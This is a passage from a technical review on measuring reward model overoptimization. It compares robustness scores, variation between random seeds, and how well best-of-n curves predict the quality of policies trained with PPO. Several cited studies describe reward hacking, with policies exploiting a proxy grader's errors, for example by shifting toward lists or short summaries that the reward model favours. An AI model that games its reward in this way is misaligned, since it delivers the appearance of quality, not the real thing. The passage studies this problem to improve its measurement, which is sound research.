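| 0.6B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 8B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

An experiment with only the smallest policy could not have told the two reward models apart, but one with only the largest would have shown a wide gap. The intervals reflect uncertainty about the ratings of these particular policies, but not the variation that retraining would add.

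Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found less dependence on policy size. They trained policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters to answer medical questions, and GPT-4o mini provided the reward by checking each response against a list of criteria. Every 25 iterations, they calculated what weighted share of the criteria GPT-4o mini had newly marked as met were rejected by all of three stronger models. This share began near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points at all three sizes. This suggests that larger policies didn't exploit this proxy's errors any faster, although the share isn't one of the robustness scores and doesn't locate a peak.

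### The same reward models under two policies

Kim and colleagues published γ for 14 reward models under two policies of similar size but different training, MetaMATH-Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B Instruct. They don't report how well the two sets agree, but the published values are enough to calculate it. With correct answers as the gold standard, the rank correlation between the policies is 0.93, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. Of the 91 pairs of reward models, 82 are in the same order under both policies.

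The agreement comes mostly from reward models that are far apart. Six of the 14 have very similar values under the MetaMATH policy:

| Reward model | γ, MetaMATH policy | γ, Llama policy |
|---|---|---|
| GRM-llama3-8B-sftreg | 0.736 | 0.772 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 0.752 | 0.736 |
| math-shepherd-mistral-7b-prm | 0.757 | 0.623 |
| ReasonEval-7B | 0.772 | 0.688 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1 | 0.782 | 0.817 |
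| Eurus-RM-7b | 0.801 | 0.743 |

Within this group, 7 of the 15 pairs change order, about as many as expected by chance. The top two models also swap places, with Skywork-o1-Open-PRM having the lowest γ under the MetaMATH policy and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM the lowest under the Llama policy. Measuring γ with one policy can therefore separate strong reward models from weak ones, but it can't reliably rank similar ones for use with another policy.

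Some of the reordering may come from reward models sharing a base model with the policy. All three reward models with Llama in their names rank lower among the 14 under the Llama policy than under the Mistral-based MetaMATH policy. The math-shepherd model, which was built on Mistral, ranks lower under the MetaMATH policy. A shared base model might give the reward model and the policy some of the same blind spots, making the reward model easier to exploit. Four reward models selected after seeing the results can't establish this, but researchers could test it by training the same reward model from several base models.

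The values of γ are less stable than the order of the reward models. With correct answers as the gold standard, γ under the Llama policy is 0.76 to 1.05 times its value under the MetaMATH policy. With a reward model as the gold standard, the ratio is 0.54 to 0.66 for the 13 reward models other than the gold model. Taken at face value, these lower ratios would mean that the same reward models overoptimize little more than half as much under the Llama policy.

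But the almost constant ratio between the two Llama columns suggests that one is a rescaled copy of the other. If so, the scaling factor could explain the drop in level. The gold-model column also has a rank correlation of 0.93 between policies, but this adds little evidence for the same reason.

The fixed-budget gold score changed less between policies in this experiment. Kim and colleagues also report the percentage of correct answers under best-of-64 on the same 500 problems. The two policies' percentages differ by 1.8 points on average and by at most 5.2, and their rank correlation is 0.88. A score near 38% on 500 problems has a standard error of about 2 points, so chance could explain much of the difference. The percentages would probably differ more if one policy were much better at math than the other.

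### Why RL uses more KL than best-of-n

KL divergence is exactly the sum of two parts. The first measures how much the distribution of proxy rewards has shifted. The second measures how much the relative probabilities of responses with the same proxy reward have changed, averaged over the optimized policy's responses.

Under best-of-n, the second part of the KL is zero because selection depends only on proxy reward. Two responses with equal proxy rewards keep the same relative probability, so all the KL comes from raising the proxy reward. RL changes the network's weights, which can also change wording and formatting that have no effect on the reward.

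Suppose that after training, a policy opens every answer with a phrase that the initial policy used in one answer out of 1,000. If the phrase affects neither the reward nor the rest of the answer, it adds log 1000, or 6.9 nats, to the KL, which is more than the KL of best-of-1024. Gao and colleagues point out that some changes to a policy increase KL without increasing proxy or gold reward. Such changes can accumulate over many RL steps.

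Suppose, for example, that RL followed curve A but needed four times as much KL to reach each gold reward. Every value of d would double, so α would fall to 0.5 and β to 0.05. The peak gold score would still be 1.25, but the peak KL would rise from 6.25 to 25 nats. Judged by β or peak KL, the reward model would look four times as robust, although the policy gained and lost the same gold reward.

The effect on γ depends on where the measurements stop. If both runs stopped at the same proxy reward, stretching the horizontal axis would multiply every area by the same factor, and γ would stay at 0.48. If both stopped at 5.93 nats, the RL run would cover only the early part of its curve, and γ would be 0.19.

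RL and best-of-n curves follow fitted formulas with different shapes, so stretching one by a fixed factor along the KL axis doesn't produce the other. The amount of extra KL that RL uses also depends on training settings. No conversion factor can therefore turn a best-of-n β or peak KL into an RL one.

### Plotting gold reward against proxy reward

Gao and colleagues found that RL and best-of-n look much more alike when proxy reward replaces KL on the horizontal axis. This makes sense, because a change in wording that doesn't affect the proxy reward no longer moves the policy along the axis.

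RL and best-of-n still produce different curves. RL initially needs a larger increase in proxy reward to achieve the same gold reward as best-of-n, but it later reaches a higher peak gold reward. A peak gold score measured with best-of-n may therefore underestimate what RL can achieve with the same reward model.

Proxy reward isn't a neutral measure of optimization either. The gold curves from Gao and colleagues' runs with and without a KL penalty coincide when plotted against KL, but the run with the penalty looks worse when they are plotted against proxy reward, because it has a higher proxy reward for the same gold reward.

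Training settings can also change the peak gold score if training stops after a fixed number of steps. Raychev and colleagues trained policies with online DPO, which generates new response pairs throughout training. Reducing the weight of the term that keeps the policy near its starting point, from 0.1 to 0.002, raised the highest gold Elo from under 400 to over 1,100, with an answer-only reward model in both cases. The runs lasted only 260 steps, so the policies with the stronger term may have had less chance to move. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty affects gold reward much as stopping early does, which fits this explanation. The peak from such a run depends on how far the optimizer got as well as on the reward model.

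Some studies check their results against a second optimizer without training a policy. Aouad and colleagues, for example, replaced best-of-n with exponential tilting, and the R² of their formula for how the peak grows with data changed by at most 0.01 in each of the five settings they tested.

Exponential tilting gives the ideal solution to RL with a KL penalty, but it is much closer to best-of-n than to PPO. Its weights depend only on proxy reward, so none of its KL comes from changes that are irrelevant to that reward. It also reweighted the same 8,192 responses per prompt that best-of-n chose from, so it could not find a new kind of response that exploits the reward model. The check supports comparing selection methods. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with policy training to future work.

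Even among selection methods, n doesn't fully determine the amount of optimization. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) analyzes soft best-of-n, in which λ sets how strongly selection favors high proxy rewards. A larger λ allows a greater gain in true reward but also increases the harm from errors in the proxy, so with an imperfect proxy, an intermediate λ gives the best balance for a given n. A soft best-of-16 score should therefore be reported with its λ.

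### What happens when the gold model changes

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen and colleagues tested the effect of the gold standard by using each of ten reward models as the gold standard for the other nine, which gave 90 pairs of gold and proxy models. They trained all ten from Llama 3 8B Instruct on the same preference data, after randomly flipping a different share of the labels for each. For best-of-n, they drew 1,280 responses to each of 2,733 prompts and scored every response with all ten models.

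Gold reward hardly fell as n grew when the gold standard was the model trained on unflipped labels, but it fell noticeably for nearly all the proxies when the gold standard was the model trained with 15% of its labels flipped. Any reward model that served as a proxy in both tests selected the same responses in both, so its robustness score would have changed only because a different model graded those responses.

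Wen and colleagues interpret the first case as mostly ordinary noise in the proxy and the second as a sign of more complex failures. But a falling gold curve shows only that the proxy and the gold model disagree about the responses the proxy ranks highest, not which of them is wrong. A gold model trained on partly flipped labels probably makes more mistakes, which could cause some of the decline.

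Errors shared by the proxy and gold models can instead hide a decline, because the gold model can't detect them. All ten models may share errors, since they started from the same base model and learned from the same comparisons. Gao and colleagues also mention correlation between reward models as a reason their synthetic results might not carry over to real settings.

Changing the gold standard doesn't always have such a large effect. Kim and colleagues published two sets of γ values for the MetaMATH policy, one against a gold reward model and one against correct answers. The two sets have a rank correlation of 0.98 across the 13 reward models other than the gold model. The gold model was the best of the 14 at picking correct answers, so the two standards were likely to agree.

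The gold standard matters more in creative writing, where answers can't be checked. Raychev and colleagues used a gold model with 32 billion parameters, which favored policies trained with answer-only reward models in seven of eight matched comparisons. When a different model, with 235 billion parameters, compared outputs from two of those settings, it preferred the answer-only policy in 42 of 80 comparisons (52.5%, 95% interval 42% to 63%).

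With 4-billion-parameter reward models, the original gold model put the answer-only policy 135 Elo points ahead, which on the usual Elo scale corresponds to winning about 68% of comparisons. In a second test, the policy won only 17 of 40. The original gold model was itself answer-only, so it may give high scores to the same responses as the answer-only reward models. The second test was too small to show which ranking is right, but it doesn't independently confirm the original one.

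The choice of gold standard can even change the shape of the curve. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter medical policy with GPT-4o mini as the proxy grader. When three stronger models graded the policy on the same criteria as the proxy, its reward rose and then leveled off. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, its score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

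They also found that a strong grader can miss a loss of quality when it grades by a list of criteria. When a policy was trained with a more accurate proxy, models that graded by the criteria preferred it to the initial policy, but models that judged overall quality without the criteria preferred the initial policy.

### The normalized drop ratio

Wen and colleagues needed a score that they could compare across ten gold models with different scales. Their normalized drop ratio is

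(G_proxy − G₀)/(G_gold − G₀).

G₀ is the initial policy's average gold reward, G_proxy is the gold reward after optimizing against the proxy, and G_gold is the gold reward after optimizing against the gold model with the same settings. Despite the name, a higher ratio is better. A ratio of 1 means optimizing against the proxy raised the gold reward as much as optimizing against the gold model did, 0 means it left the gold reward unchanged, and a negative value means it lowered the gold reward.

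The ratio doesn't depend on the gold model's units, so multiplying all gold rewards by a positive constant, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change it. It doesn't use the proxy's scores, so it avoids the scaling problem that affects γ. It can also partly correct for differences between policies. If a larger policy gains 20% less than a smaller one from both the proxy and the gold model, the two policies have the same ratio.

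Under best-of-n, the ratio has a simple meaning when the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise. Let V be the variance of the gold reward, N the variance of the noise, and m the average of the highest of n draws from a standard normal distribution. Selecting by the gold model gains m√V, and selecting by the proxy gains mV/√(V + N). The ratio is therefore

√(V/(V + N)),

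which is the correlation between the proxy and gold rewards. It is 0.71 when the variances are equal, and it is the same for every n.

A ratio that changes with n is therefore a sign of something other than this kind of noise. If gold rewards are normally distributed, curve A's ratio falls from 0.56 at best-of-16 to 0.38 at best-of-1024, and curve B's falls from 0.51 to 0.42. The two curves swap ranks between these budgets, so the ratio has the same weakness as any fixed-budget score.

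Under the noise model, swapping the proxy and gold models would also leave the ratio unchanged. Wen and colleagues' ratios showed no obvious symmetry of this kind, so the noise model doesn't describe their reward models well.

The ratio is less dependable under RL. With best-of-n, no proxy can select better responses from a pool than the gold model, so the ratio can't exceed 1. With RL, G_gold comes from a separate training run. If that run gains little, the denominator is close to zero and small errors can produce huge ratios. The two runs can also end at different KLs even with the same settings. Wen and colleagues first defined the loss from using a proxy at a fixed KL, but adopted the simpler ratio because KL is hard to control and the best possible policy is unknown. They report more extreme ratios under PPO than under best-of-n.

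Removing the units of the gold reward still leaves the ratio dependent on the gold model. If two gold models disagree about which responses are best, they will give the same proxy different ratios, and the formula gives no way to tell which gold model is closer to what people want.

### What needs to stay fixed

Scores from two experiments are comparable only if both experiments use the same optimizer and settings, initial policy, prompts, gold model, units, method of calculating KL and range of n.

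A published curve averages over prompts, so its peak depends on the mix of prompts. If half the prompts follow curve A and half follow curve B, the average curve has α = 0.9 and β = 0.15, and it peaks at 9 nats with a gold reward of 1.35. Changing the proportions could move the peak anywhere from 6.25 to 16 nats.

Units can differ even when two studies both report gold reward in standard deviations. Aouad and colleagues divided all gains by one fixed reference value. Dividing each policy's gains by the standard deviation of its own responses instead would exaggerate the gains of a policy with very uniform responses.

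The KL calculation can also vary between studies. Wen and colleagues used base-2 logarithms in the best-of-n formula, log n − (n − 1)/n. If they changed only the logarithm, the result is in neither nats nor bits, because the second term would need converting too. Best-of-16 would have a KL of 3.06 instead of 1.84 nats, and best-of-1280 would have 9.32 instead of 6.16. These values are 67% and 51% too high, so no single factor could convert a peak KL or β from that scale to nats.

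Optimizer settings may differ even within one paper. Kim and colleagues ran PPO on the Llama policy with twice the learning rate they used for the MetaMATH policy, and with a KL penalty of 0.08 instead of 0.05. A difference between the two policies' PPO results could therefore come from the settings.

For best-of-n, researchers could avoid many of these problems by publishing the proxy and gold scores of every response in their pools. Anyone could then recompute the curves with the same units, KL formula and range of n. If the researchers also published the responses, others could add new reward models or try a different gold standard without generating new responses.

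## How much do the scores vary between random seeds?

Developers who retrain a reward model with the same data and settings but a different random seed (the number that determines a program's random choices) get different weights and a different gold curve. A difference between two training methods might therefore come from the seeds, so anyone claiming that one method beats the other has to account for this variation. Someone choosing between published reward models can ignore it, because the weights they download won't change.

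### Sources of variation

Five kinds of chance can change a robustness score.

| Source | What changes |
|---|---|
| Reward model's pretraining seed | The initial weights of the underlying language model and the sample of text it learns from |
| Reward model's fine-tuning seed | The initial weights of the output layer and the order of the comparisons |
| Policy's training seed | The responses sampled during RL, and therefore every later update |
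| Sampled responses | The responses used to measure gold reward |
| Sampled prompts | The prompts used to measure gold reward |

Best-of-n doesn't train the policy, so it has no policy seed. Studying reward model seeds also takes less compute with best-of-n, because every reward model can score the same pool of responses.

Using more prompts and responses reduces measurement error but not the variation between training seeds. Suppose a score has a standard deviation of 0.20 between training seeds and a measurement error of 0.02. The score from one trained reward model then estimates the method's average score to within about 0.20, and using ten times as many prompts would barely reduce that error. Averaging the scores of five trained reward models would reduce it to about 0.09.

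*What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons on RL, warns against using the spread between prompts to decide how many seeds to run. With the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, each method needs about

15.7(σ/Δ)²

seeds, where σ is the standard deviation between seeds and Δ is the true difference between the methods. In the runs it describes, σ was about 0.05, so detecting a 5-point difference takes 16 seeds per method and a 2-point difference takes 99.

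### Similar accuracy, different choices

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, varied the pretraining seed and the fine-tuning seed separately. They pretrained T5 language models from scratch at three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, using five seeds for each size. They then fine-tuned every model five times per task, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. Within each group of 25, accuracy on held-out data was nearly the same. For the largest models, accuracy at judging summaries of Reddit posts averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

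Their choices differed much more. When two of these models each picked the best of 64 summaries, they agreed 43% of the time if they shared a pretraining seed and 26% if they didn't. The researchers also had the reward models grade each other's choices:

| Reward model grading the selected summary | Score at n = 1 | Score at n = 64 | Share of the selecting model's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one that selected it | 0.67 | 2.88 | 100% |
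| Same pretraining seed, different fine-tuning seed | 0.67 | 2.63 | 89% |
| Different pretraining seed | 0.67 | 2.35 | 76% |

At n = 2, the shares were 90% and 76%, almost the same as those in the last column. Independent, normally distributed noise in each reward model would produce this pattern. In that case, 76% of the variance in a reward model's scores is common to all seeds, about 13% comes from the pretraining seed and about 11% comes from the fine-tuning seed.

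However, noise of this kind wouldn't make the robustness scores vary. Two reward models with equal amounts of independent noise often select different responses, but their gold curves are the same when averaged over many prompts. Seeds change the scores only if they change how much error a reward model has or how it fails under heavy optimization.

Eisenstein and colleagues' RL experiments suggest that seeds do affect failures under heavy optimization. They ran PPO at several strengths of KL penalty, using either a single reward model or the average score of five. A larger reward model provided the gold reward. These are the results for the smallest reward models on a task that involved replying as a helpful assistant:

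| KL penalty | Single reward models, averaged | Five fine-tuning seeds combined | Five pretraining seeds combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

Combining reward models cancels errors that are specific to one seed. It made little difference under a strong penalty, which kept the policy close to its starting point, and a large difference under a weak one. These errors therefore mattered most when the policy had moved far from its starting point, which is where β has the most influence on the curve. Eisenstein and colleagues don't report how much individual reward models varied around the average, so these results don't give a standard deviation for any score.

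Some flaws appeared with only some seeds. The researchers optimized policies against five mid-sized reward models with different pretraining seeds. With three of the models, about half of the policies' replies became lists, compared with only about 8% of the replies in the preference data.

Other flaws appeared in every seed. All the reward models trained to judge factual consistency pushed policies toward short summaries with few numbers. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that adding reward models to an ensemble removes their independent errors, but the policy still converges to one that reflects any bias the models share. Five seeds with the same flaw could have similar gold curves that all peak early, so a small spread between seeds is not evidence of robustness.

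### Gold curves from individual seeds

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* plots separate gold curves for five 44-million-parameter proxies that differed only in their fine-tuning seed. The researchers ran best-of-n on 1,000 prompts with n up to 12,500 (a KL divergence of 8.4 nats). Gold reward eventually fell with some proxies but not others.

Validation loss, the reward model's average error on held-out comparisons, didn't predict which curves would fall. The proxy with the highest loss wasn't overoptimized, while some with lower losses were. This counts against Gao and colleagues' hypothesis that reward models with equal validation loss are equally robust, although the differences in loss were small.

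The paper gives no numbers for the individual curves, but it reports how often an ensemble's responses beat each single proxy's. For the ensemble that penalized disagreement, the standard deviation of this win rate across the five proxies was between 0.8 and 1.4 points under best-of-n, depending on proxy size and label noise. With 1,000 prompts, a win rate near 60% has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so chance could explain most of that spread.

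The five proxies therefore seem to have selected responses of similar quality at n = 12,500, even though some gold curves had passed their peak and others hadn't. This is plausible because gold curves are flat near the peak, so a small difference in gold reward can change whether a curve appears to have passed it. The similar quality also suggests that peak KL varied much more between these seeds than gold reward did.

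Under PPO, the standard deviation of the win rate was higher, at 3.1 to 3.7 points. When PPO optimized the average of the five proxies' scores, the variance between those scores almost tripled during training with clean labels and grew about 2.5 times with 25% label noise.

The researchers used three policy seeds for their main PPO comparison and one elsewhere, because they saw little variation between policy seeds. *Joint Reward Modeling* (2026) also found little variation when it repeated RL three times with one image-editing reward model. The gains on two benchmarks were 0.95 ± 0.06 and 0.48 ± 0.04, so the spreads were about 6% and 8% of the gains.

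*Why2Speak* (2026) found the opposite when it compared two reward objectives over three RL seeds each. Its measure of behavioral dependence varied more between runs than between objectives, with values of 0.046, −0.070 and 0.110 for one objective and 0.080, 0.110 and 0.063 for the other. Neither paper measured a gold curve, but together they show that researchers can't assume one policy seed is enough.

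### What an average over seeds can hide

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* used more seeds than most papers, with eight for every method except one, which had four. The study ran four rounds of collecting preferences, training a reward model and running PPO. Differences between its seeds therefore combine variation from reward model fine-tuning, policy training and sampled responses, but all the runs started from the same pretrained models. Each seed took about 35 hours of training on one A100 GPU, and gold scoring took about 18 hours more.

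One method started each round from a blend of the previous round's initial and final policies. Average gold reward improved from round to round, but plots of the individual seeds show that the method couldn't recover those that had strongly overoptimized. A developer who trains a single policy would want to know how often seeds fail this way, as well as the average reward.

How the study averages its seeds can also change the curve's shape. It pools checkpoints from all seeds, groups them by KL and averages the gold reward in each group. If some seeds reach a higher KL than others, the highest-KL groups contain only those seeds. Suppose four seeds stay at a gold reward of 1.0 and stop at 150 nats, while four others stay at 0.5 and continue to 250. The averaged curve drops from 0.75 to 0.5 at 150 nats, although gold reward didn't fall in any run. Reporting the number of seeds in each group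 would reveal this.

The study used maximum mean discrepancy to measure the distance between the proxy and gold reward distributions. In every round, this distance fell at first and then rose at high KL, with the fastest rise in the first round. But these distributions describe responses to 2,000 test instructions, so their spread doesn't measure variation between seeds.

Kim and colleagues also redrew some of their benchmark responses with a different seed and recalculated how well benchmark scores predict γ. In one design, r² changed from 0.820 to 0.819. This doesn't test how much γ itself varies between seeds, because they reused the same γ values, each from a single published version of a reward model.

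Six reward models had γ values between 0.736 and 0.801. If γ varied between training seeds with a standard deviation of just 5%, or about 0.04, retraining could easily reorder them. That wouldn't affect a choice between the published models, but it would undermine conclusions about which training method was better.

### A five-seed example

No published study appears to have measured how much all four scores vary between seeds, but an invented example can show how the same variation affects each score. Suppose five seeds of one reward model all have α = 1 under best-of-n, while β ranges from 0.16 to 0.24. The middle seed is curve A. As before, the proxy reward equals d, and γ covers the range up to best-of-1024.

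| β | Gold reward at best-of-16 | Peak gold score | γ | Peak KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 1.06 | 1.56 | 0.35 | 9.77 |
| 0.18 | 1.02 | 1.39 | 0.41 | 7.72 |
| 0.20 | 0.99 | 1.25 | 0.48 | 6.25 |
| 0.22 | 0.95 | 1.14 | 0.56 | 5.17 |
| 0.24 | 0.91 | 1.04 | 0.64 | 4.34 |
| Mean | 0.99 | 1.28 | 0.49 | 6.65 |
| Standard deviation | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 2.15 |
| Standard deviation as a share of the mean | 6% | 16% | 23% | 32% |

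β itself has a standard deviation of 16% of its mean. With α = 1, the peak gold score is 1/(4β), so it varies by the same percentage as β. The peak KL is 1/(4β²), so it varies by about twice as much. The gold reward at best-of-16 varies least because the bend has subtracted little by then.

A lower percentage doesn't necessarily make a score better at distinguishing reward models, because a score that responds weakly to β also shows smaller differences between reward models. Reward models A and B differ by 0.35 in peak gold score and by 0.087 at best-of-16. If B's scores vary between seeds as much as A's, then by the formula above, detecting the difference takes about six seeds per reward model with the peak gold score and about seven with best-of-16.

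The order of the percentages also depends on assuming that only β varies. If α and β changed by the same percentage from seed to seed, every seed would have the same peak KL, while the peak gold score and the gold reward at best-of-16 would change by that percentage.

Three of the five peaks lie beyond n = 1,024, which is 5.93 nats. If a researcher stopped there and recorded 5.93 nats for each of those three seeds, the spread in peak KL would be 13% instead of 32%, and the score would look more repeatable than it is. The median peak KL would also be only a lower bound, because more than half of the curves would not have peaked yet.

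### Averaging curves or averaging scores

Researchers with several seeds can average the gold curves and find the peak of the averaged curve, or find each seed's peak and average those. The first method never gives a higher peak gold score than the second. At any amount of optimization, each seed's gold reward is at most its own peak, so the averaged curve never rises above the average of the peaks. The two methods agree only if all the curves peak at the same amount of optimization.

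In the five-seed example, the averaged curve peaks at 1.25, while the individual peaks average 1.28. The gap is wider when the curves differ more. For curves A and B, the averaged curve peaks at 1.35, while the individual peaks average 1.43.

The peak KL also depends on whether averaging comes before or after finding the peak. In the five-seed example, the averaged curve peaks at 6.25 nats, while the five separate peak KLs average 6.65 nats. The fixed-budget gold score is the same either way because it uses only one point on each curve.

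Averaging the peaks is better when developers use gold scores to find the best stopping point for their own reward model, while taking the peak of the averaged curve is better when they have to choose one budget before they know which seed they will get.

Measurement error widens the gap between the average of the seeds' peaks and the peak of their averaged curve. Noise biases each seed's peak upward, and averaging the peaks keeps that bias. Averaging the curves first reduces it because some of the noise cancels before the researcher finds the maximum.

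### Intervals that include seeds and prompts

Resampling only the prompts gives an interval for one particular reward model. An interval for a training method has to include seeds as well, which a researcher can do as follows:

1. Draw reward model seeds at random with replacement, as many as the study trained.
2. Draw prompts in the same way, keeping all the responses to each one, and use the same prompts for every seed.
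3. Recompute the curves and the score.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

The researcher should use the same prompts for every seed because an unusually hard set of prompts lowers all the curves together. Drawing different prompts for each seed would treat these shared errors as independent and make the interval too narrow. If the study trained several policies against each reward model, the researcher should draw reward models first and then draw from the policies trained against each one. To compare two training methods, the researcher should use the same prompts for both and record the difference in their scores for each draw.

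With only a few seeds, resampling still gives intervals that are too narrow. In the five-seed example, resampling the seeds gives an interval of about 1.11 to 1.44 for the average peak gold score. The standard t-interval, which accounts for the uncertainty in a standard deviation estimated from only five values, is 1.02 to 1.53. For the average peak KL, the t-interval is 4.0 to 9.3 nats, which corresponds to about 140 to 30,000 responses per prompt.

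If all the seeds start from the same pretrained model, as in most of these studies, even the wider interval leaves out variation from pretraining. In Eisenstein and colleagues' comparisons of reward models, changing the pretraining seed caused about as much disagreement as changing the fine-tuning seed.

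## Do the scores predict the quality of policies trained on the reward model?

Best-of-n doesn't change the policy's weights, but many developers want to use a reward model to train a policy. A robustness score computed from best-of-n curves helps them only if reward models with better scores also produce better trained policies. Researchers have tested this for two of the four scores, γ and the peak gold score. No published study appears to have tested it for the peak KL or for the coefficients α and β, or to have compared all four scores on the same reward models.

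### γ against best-of-64 and PPO

Kim and colleagues compared γ with three outcomes: best-of-64 accuracy on MATH500, best-of-64 accuracy on Gaokao-math (390 problems from the Chinese college entrance exam, translated into English), and accuracy on MATH500 after PPO training. They report strong relationships with all three, including an r² above 0.7 for PPO.

They also published the result for each reward model, so we can check whether γ predicts these outcomes better than a simpler score. The table gives r² values between γ and correct answers, calculated from their results. The last column replaces γ with best-of-64 accuracy on MATH500, a fixed-budget gold score.

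| Outcome | Policy | Reward models | r² with γ | r² with best-of-64 on MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-64, MATH500 | MetaMATH | 14 | 0.99 | – |
| Best-of-64, MATH500 | Llama | 14 | 0.95 | – |
| Best-of-64, Gaokao-math | MetaMATH | 14 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Best-of-64, Gaokao-math | Llama | 14 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| PPO, MATH500 | MetaMATH | 10 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| PPO, MATH500 | Llama | 9 | 0.82 | 0.72 |

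Much of the agreement in the first two rows arises because γ and best-of-64 come from the same gold curve, measured with the same policy, problems and reward model. γ summarizes the curve from n = 1 to n = 1,024, and best-of-64 is one point on it. Any score that depends on the curve's height would agree closely with best-of-64.

Gaokao-math is a fairer test because its problems are new, though the policy and the selection method are still the same. Best-of-64 accuracy on MATH500 predicts the outcome there as well as γ does for the MetaMATH policy, and better than γ does for the Llama policy. Measuring this accuracy takes one-sixteenth as many responses as measuring γ.

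### How much the PPO result can support

The PPO comparison matters most, but it covers few reward models. Kim and colleagues didn't have the computing power to run PPO with all 14. They also left all five process reward models out of the Llama policy's PPO runs, because those models need solutions divided into steps, which the policy didn't reliably produce. The excluded five include the two reward models with the lowest γ.

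With ten reward models, the 95% interval is roughly 0.2 to 0.9 for an r² of 0.7, and 0.27 to 0.94 for an r² of 0.75. γ might therefore account for anywhere from a quarter of the variation in PPO accuracy to nearly all of it. Some relationship almost certainly exists, because unrelated quantities would produce an r² as high as 0.75 only about once in a thousand tries. The relationship doesn't depend on the two best reward models, since r² is still 0.70 without them. r² falls further, to 0.61, when all ten are kept but γ is measured against the gold reward model instead of correct answers.

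The PPO accuracies are close together. For the MetaMATH policy they run from 26.0% to 30.2%, a difference of 21 problems out of 500, and each accuracy has a standard error of about 2 points. Comparing two policies on the same problems is more precise if they mostly solve the same ones. But if exactly one of the two is right on 100 of the 500 problems, the difference between their accuracies still has a standard error of about 2 points. In that case, the best and worst policies are barely distinguishable, and those in between can't be distinguished.

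Random error in the outcome usually weakens a correlation, so the true relationship could be stronger than the measured one. The individual results are still unreliable. For example, Eurus-RM-7b has a mediocre γ of 0.801 and Skywork-o1-Open-PRM has the lowest, 0.416, but the policies trained on them scored almost the same, 29.2% and 29.4%.

The effect is also small. For the MetaMATH policy, a 0.1 decrease in γ is associated with a gain of about 4.9 points in best-of-64 accuracy but only 0.6 points in PPO accuracy. A low learning rate and a KL penalty may have kept the PPO policies close to their starting point. If so, the experiment mostly tested how useful the reward models are under light optimization and was unlikely to reveal failures that occur under heavy optimization. The results tables don't include the policies' accuracy before PPO, so they don't show how much the training helped.

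There is no clear evidence that γ predicts PPO results better than best-of-64 accuracy does. The two r² values are nearly equal for the MetaMATH policy. The gap is wider for the Llama policy, but a standard test for comparing two correlations gives a p-value of about 0.12. The two scores are hard to tell apart because they rank reward models in almost the same order.

### The decline at very high correlation

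Because γ takes so much computation, Kim and colleagues looked for a benchmark that tracks it but needs less. They tried 16 designs. Each pairs correct and incorrect responses to the MATH500 problems and measures how often the reward model ranks the correct ones higher. The designs differ in how many responses they use, where the responses come from and how they count a success.

Designs that had little relation to γ also predicted downstream results poorly. Among those with a closer relation, however, Kim and colleagues found that one design with an r² close to 0.9 with γ had an r² of only 0.74 with PPO accuracy, while another that tracked γ less closely reached 0.83. They interpret this as Goodhart's law applied to the metric itself, and they recommend using γ to check benchmarks without aiming for a perfect match.

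The published benchmark scores are enough to identify the two designs. Both use the same six responses to each problem, three correct and three incorrect, drawn from a mix of language models. Strict scoring counts a problem as a success only if every correct response outscores every incorrect one. Pairwise scoring gives partial credit for each of the nine pairs of correct and incorrect responses ranked in the right order. The table covers the eight designs whose r² with γ is above 0.5, with γ again measured against correct answers, using the MetaMATH policy.

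| Correct against incorrect responses | Scoring | r² with γ | r² with PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 against 3, mixed models | Strict | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| 1 against 9, mixed models | Strict | 0.94 | 0.67 |
| 1 against 3, mixed models | Strict | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| 3 against 3, mixed models | Pairwise | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| 1 against 9, mixed models | Pairwise | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| 1 against 1, mixed models | Strict | 0.82 | 0.73 |
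| 1 against 1, incorrect from Qwen1.5-7B only | Strict | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| 3 in different styles against 3 from mixed models | Pairwise | 0.68 | 0.75 |

The peak is a single design, the one that reached 0.83. Without it, r² with PPO shows no decline as r² with γ rises from 0.68 to 0.94. The gap between 0.74 and 0.83 is also well within chance. If the two designs predicted PPO equally well, a gap at least this large would appear about a third of the time with ten reward models. The gap is smaller for the Llama policy, where the corresponding values are 0.78 and 0.82. The best of 16 designs, chosen after seeing the results, also tends to look better than it is.

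Kim and colleagues also offer an explanation that doesn't need Goodhart's law. Best-of-n depends on which response scores highest, so strict scoring suits it, whereas PPO also learns from the scores of ordinary responses. With PPO, pairwise scoring did slightly better than strict scoring under both policies, in each of the two designs where they tried both kinds of scoring. These four comparisons share most of their reward models, so they are weak evidence, but they fit the idea that a benchmark can match γ too closely because γ comes from best-of-n. Goodhart's law in the usual sense doesn't apply, because nobody had tuned the benchmarks to match γ.

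### Three summaries of the curve against human votes

In 2024, Frick and colleagues compared three summaries of a best-of-n curve with human judgments of trained policies. They measured the curve, which they call best-of-K, for K from 1 to 32 on five benchmarks with checkable answers, covering general knowledge, math, science, coding and following instructions. The summaries are the curve's peak, its value at K = 32 (the end score) and the squared error against the best response available, averaged over prompts and all 32 values of K.

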